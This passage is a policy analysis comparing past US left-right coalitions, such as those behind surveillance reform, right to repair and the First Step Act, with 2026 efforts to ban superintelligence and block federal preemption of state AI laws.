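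Six of the eight coalitions went through a change of party in the White House. A president or party leader had taken a side in all six, so that alone can't explain why some lasted. It seems to matter more whether presidents from the two parties disagreed. Every president since George W. Bush has defended Section 702 in office, so opposition to it never became one party's position for long. Biden's and Trump's administrations both supported the right to repair, and both took Google to court. On net neutrality, Obama and Trump took opposite sides, and their parties in Congress stayed divided. The Fed's critics fit this pattern less well, because Trump endorsed an audit in 2016 and then did little about it.

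Coalitions whose members agreed on a remedy also tended to last, as those for surveillance reform and the right to repair did. Antitrust is an exception, because its supporters stayed together despite wanting different things. However, they have fewer Republican senators as sponsors than they once did.

The best predictor of a coalition's success is whether states could act alone. Vermont got food companies to print labels, and state repair laws changed what Apple sells. Net neutrality survives mainly as state law. The clearest exception is the 2015 law that ended the bulk collection of phone records, which passed because the old law had expired. State laws and expiry dates both help by leaving the other side worse off if Congress does nothing. Without either, opponents can simply wait, because the coalition has to get a new law through the House, the Senate and the White House.

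If Congress passes anything, it will probably be a weaker substitute for the ban. Almost every coalition's proposal faced a weaker substitute, so the existence of one doesn't predict that the ban will fail.

These patterns rest on little evidence. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, and eight cases can cover at most eight. The helpful answers also tend to occur together. Repair supporters had a shared remedy, money at stake and friendly states, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. All eight coalitions are famous, and the many that fell apart before anyone wrote about them might look different. The outcomes are also matters of judgment, since someone who cared mainly about phone records would count surveillance reform as a success.

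### Criminal-justice reform as a check

The patterns should also hold for coalitions outside the table, such as the one behind the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences and let more prisoners earn early release. Congress passed the act in December 2018, by 87 to 12 in the Senate and 358 to 36 in the House, and Trump signed it. The coalition had begun in the states more than a decade earlier. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) describes how Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Oklahoma and the Carolinas led efforts to send fewer people to prison.

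Left and right shared that goal for different reasons. Liberals tended to blame structural racism for the size of the prison population, and conservatives blamed big government, according to New America's *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (2015). States hold most of the country's prisoners and could act alone. Obama supported reform, and Trump eventually did too. A coalition with those answers should last and win mostly in the states, as this one did.

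A material stake matters less to whether a coalition lasts. Texas passed a landmark prison reform in 2007, when it had a healthy surplus. Dagan and Teles (2014) point this out in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom*, in response to skeptics who thought conservatives had changed their minds about prisons to save money. The coalition for surveillance reform also lasted without a material stake.

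The case also shows that predictions of a coalition's end can be wrong. A federal sentencing bill failed in 2016, and the allies blamed each other. In The Marshall Project's *Can This Marriage Be Saved* (2017), an ACLU lobbyist says Republicans didn't want to give Obama an achievement before the election, while a conservative ally says Democrats stopped compromising because they expected Hillary Clinton to win. After Trump won, many observers thought reform in Washington was finished, according to Cato Unbound's *Wrong on Crime* (2016). Even Steven Teles, who had studied the alliance closely, feared that its era was ending. Congress passed the First Step Act two years later.

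Dagan and Teles's explanation for the change on the right is less encouraging for opponents of superintelligence. Crime had fallen so far that voters no longer named it among the country's most important problems, so Republicans had less to gain from being tough on it. Conservative insiders then presented prison reform as a conservative idea, under the name "Right on Crime." Activists on both sides kept their cooperation quiet to protect their standing with their own camps. Hurlburt and Polimedio add that neither party needed the issue to hold its supporters together, and that the prison industry was a weak opponent.

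AI in late 2026 has almost none of these advantages. Voters care a great deal about it, and AI companies are among the richest in the world. Sanders and Steve Bannon have attended the same summit in front of reporters (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026).

Criminal-justice reform is also a fairly easy test, because it is the best-known success of its kind. We would learn more from a campaign that had the same answers but failed.

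### How the AI coalition compares

The answers for AI depend on what the coalition is trying to do.

| | Blocking federal preemption | Banning superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader took a side | Yes, Trump wants preemption | Yes, Trump opposes a ban |
| Shared remedy | Yes, leave state laws in place | No |
| Material stake in both parties | Yes | Very little so far |
| Recurring deadline | No | No |
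| States could act | Yes | Only partly |
| Weaker substitute | Yes, a temporary or partial override | Yes, many |

People who want to keep state laws don't have to agree about superintelligence, or even about which state laws are good. A ban requires much more agreement. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. Greg Casar wants Congress to write the limits and pay for regulators to enforce them. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* concludes that Bannon and Casar disagree about who should have the power to restrain the industry.

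They may be closer than that suggests. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require government approval before the release of an advanced system. If left and right ever agree on one remedy, it will more likely be an approval requirement than a ban. But Hurlburt and Polimedio found that the great majority of left-right coalitions appeal to personal liberty, shared moral values or lower spending. A prohibition could be a moral cause for both sides, but it would be hard to persuade conservatives to support a new cabinet department on any of those grounds.

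States can do less about superintelligence than they could about food. Vermont had power over food companies because they wanted to sell there. A state could stop a company from selling a superintelligent system to its residents, but the company could still build the system elsewhere, and supporters of a ban worry about building it as much as selling it.

Many people have a stake in AI generally through their jobs or electricity bills. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a spring 2026 article in journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, casts doubt on whether this will produce an effective coalition. Some of AI's critics think it could kill everyone, while others dismiss that warning as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told the newsletter that Sanders's remarks about human survival had alienated some people on the labor left. Merchant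 also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy.

Local campaigns against data centers have been far more successful, but their aims are narrower. One developer gave up on a site in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north. The neighbors in Matthews had won and may have had no reason to keep campaigning. By contrast, the largest AI safety protest in American history, according to Understanding AI, drew 200 people in March.

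The hacking incidents and the midterm elections, which came after that article, made AI a much bigger issue. But AI's critics still don't agree on a remedy, so the newsletter's main doubt remains.

### Whether Democratic support will hurt the cause

Progressives have started to treat a ban as a Democratic priority, which worries some people who want Republican votes. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that they shouldn't worry so much. He thinks that adopting a popular cause makes a politician look better without making the cause look worse. He notes that Trump retreated on tariffs and what he calls the occupation of Minneapolis while facing intense partisan criticism. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. Lovely also wants donors to support right-wing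 groups that work on AI risk.

In Lovely's examples, critics got Trump to stop doing two unpopular things. The examples are weaker evidence about winning a ban, because supporting a pause would require Trump to take a new action that he thinks would hurt the stock market. Lovely himself expects getting that support to be exceedingly difficult.

Net neutrality is an obvious counterexample. Many Republican voters liked it, but their party opposed it in Congress, and Gun Owners of America left the coalition. Lovely limits his claim to issues as prominent and popular as AI, so he could reply that few people had heard of net neutrality.

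The nuclear freeze is therefore a better test. It stayed popular in national polls after Reagan attacked it, so Lovely seems right about voters. But most Republican legislators sided with Reagan.

The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* draws the opposite lesson from climate change. It argues that support from both parties is unstable because opponents will deliberately try to break it up, and it advises recruiting champions in each party and giving each side its own reason to care. A skeptical comment, *climate change issue worked out with polarization involved*, replies that climate change is a bipartisan issue in most countries and that polarization hasn't harmed the results much. That may be true elsewhere, but Hurlburt and Polimedio think polarization helped defeat the American cap-and-trade bill in 2009. A superintelligence ban depends more on the United States than climate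 policy does, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence are there.

If one party adopts the cause as its own, that probably does the coalition little harm when it is trying to block something, since Democrats will soon control both chambers. It hurts more when the coalition needs Republican votes to pass a new law.

### Stopping preemption

Congress will probably not pass a broad override of state AI laws before January 2029, when the new Democratic majorities' term ends. The main House bill for this is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed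 letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

Trahan's version would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and those senators could demand a stricter override in return. Such a deal is the greatest danger to the blocking coalition. The Organic Trade Association agreed to national preemption in 2016 in exchange for a rule its members could accept, and some AI safety groups might agree to it in exchange for audits and incident reports. If the federal rules get stronger, the coalition is likely to split.

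A temporary override of state laws is a plausible compromise. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date would eventually help the states' defenders, because the industry would need votes to renew the override. But the override could still block state laws during the years that matter most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes the idea because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

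The coalition could also win in Congress and lose elsewhere, as opponents of the pesticide makers did when the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto. Trump's Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, but Colorado weakened its law without any new federal statute.

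State laws are also the most likely route to a national law. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass different AI rules, companies will have the same reason to ask Congress for a single standard that food manufacturers had.

### Passing a ban

Even if every Democrat in Congress supported a ban, it would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, reaching the two-thirds needed in each chamber would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, again with every Democrat in favor. The right-to-repair campaign has often won that many Republicans in state legislatures, but no coalition in the table has done so in Congress against a Republican president's wishes.

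If Sanders brings back the full bill, it will probably become a mostly Democratic measure, much as net neutrality did. It might get a hearing or a vote in the House. Some members would then vote for it knowing it could not become law, as many did with the freeze.

A narrower bill would have a better chance. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Unlike Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence, Khanna's prohibition could end. The bill might appeal to Republicans who dislike the idea of a new department. The industry would still resist it, because companies already use AI to build better AI.

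Trahan's rewrite contains an obvious substitute for a ban, because it would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement without prohibiting it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants companies to be able to shut their systems down. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." Congress is much more likely to pass some combination of these than a ban. They would be more useful than scannable food labels, especially the power to suspend. But a secretary who answers to the president would decide whether to use that power, and might not. Only the president's appointees could enforce the TikTok law, and they did not enforce it when its deadline passed.

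Trump could shift these odds by changing his mind. Many Republican voters would probably follow him, and an executive order could take effect much sooner than a law, though the next president could revoke the order just as quickly.

If a Democrat who supports a ban wins the presidency in 2028 and Republican leaders oppose it, the parties will probably divide as they did over net neutrality. A regulator might then impose limits that the next Republican administration removes. If a group of Republican senators sponsored a ban while Trump still opposed it, that would be good evidence that this forecast is too pessimistic.

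### Ways AI may be different

The freeze was the only one of the eight demands that called for an agreement with a foreign rival. Tom's Guide suggests that getting other countries to agree could be one of the ban's biggest challenges. Checking that they complied would be another, as it was for the freeze. A large data center is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell from outside whether it is being used to train a forbidden system or to answer customers' questions.

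Inspectors could try to track the chips instead, since advanced models need so many of them. But developers can use chips located in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to deal with Chinese companies renting restricted chips through data centers abroad. House leaders of both parties support using the annual defense bill to add new limits on chip sales to China. Like the TikTok law, those limits target a Chinese threat and appeal to the center of both parties, so they will probably pass long before a ban does.

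AI companies' requests for a slower pace are also unusual. Campbell Soup and Apple broke with their industries too, but only after states had passed labeling or repair laws. The AI companies' requests should make some federal law more likely, but they make a ban less likely because they offer a slower pace as a substitute.

Employees of the AI companies could matter more than workers did in the earlier cases. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the March protest, aimed it at people who had joined Anthropic expecting the company to be responsible. In 2025 he spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, asking the company to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. He left the details of the pause vague, which helped him attract supporters but could divide them later, as vague wording divided supporters of the antitrust bills.

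A serious accident could move Congress faster than any campaign. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties proposing bills after AI systems hacked other companies. But *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) cautions that a law may still not come quickly. Congress took two years to end bulk phone collection after Edward Snowden's disclosures, even with an expiry date to force a vote. An attack can also turn legislators against limits on surveillance, as the Orlando shooting did when the House rejected a warrant requirement days later. After a disaster, legislators tend to use proposals that are already written. For AI, most of those are about security, liability and reporting, so another hacking incident would probably help those proposals more than a ban.

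Time may be the most important difference between these precedents and a superintelligence ban. Criminal-justice reformers spent more than a decade working in the states before the First Step Act. Vermont passed its labeling law in 2014, and campaigners were still in court over the federal version in 2025. If superintelligence is decades away, opponents have time to build that kind of support, and their coalition's survival through the next few presidencies would matter a great deal. If it is only a few years away, they need a decision from Trump or his immediate successor. State laws could help in the meantime by making companies report accidents and publish their safety plans, but they can't stop a company from building superintelligence in another state.
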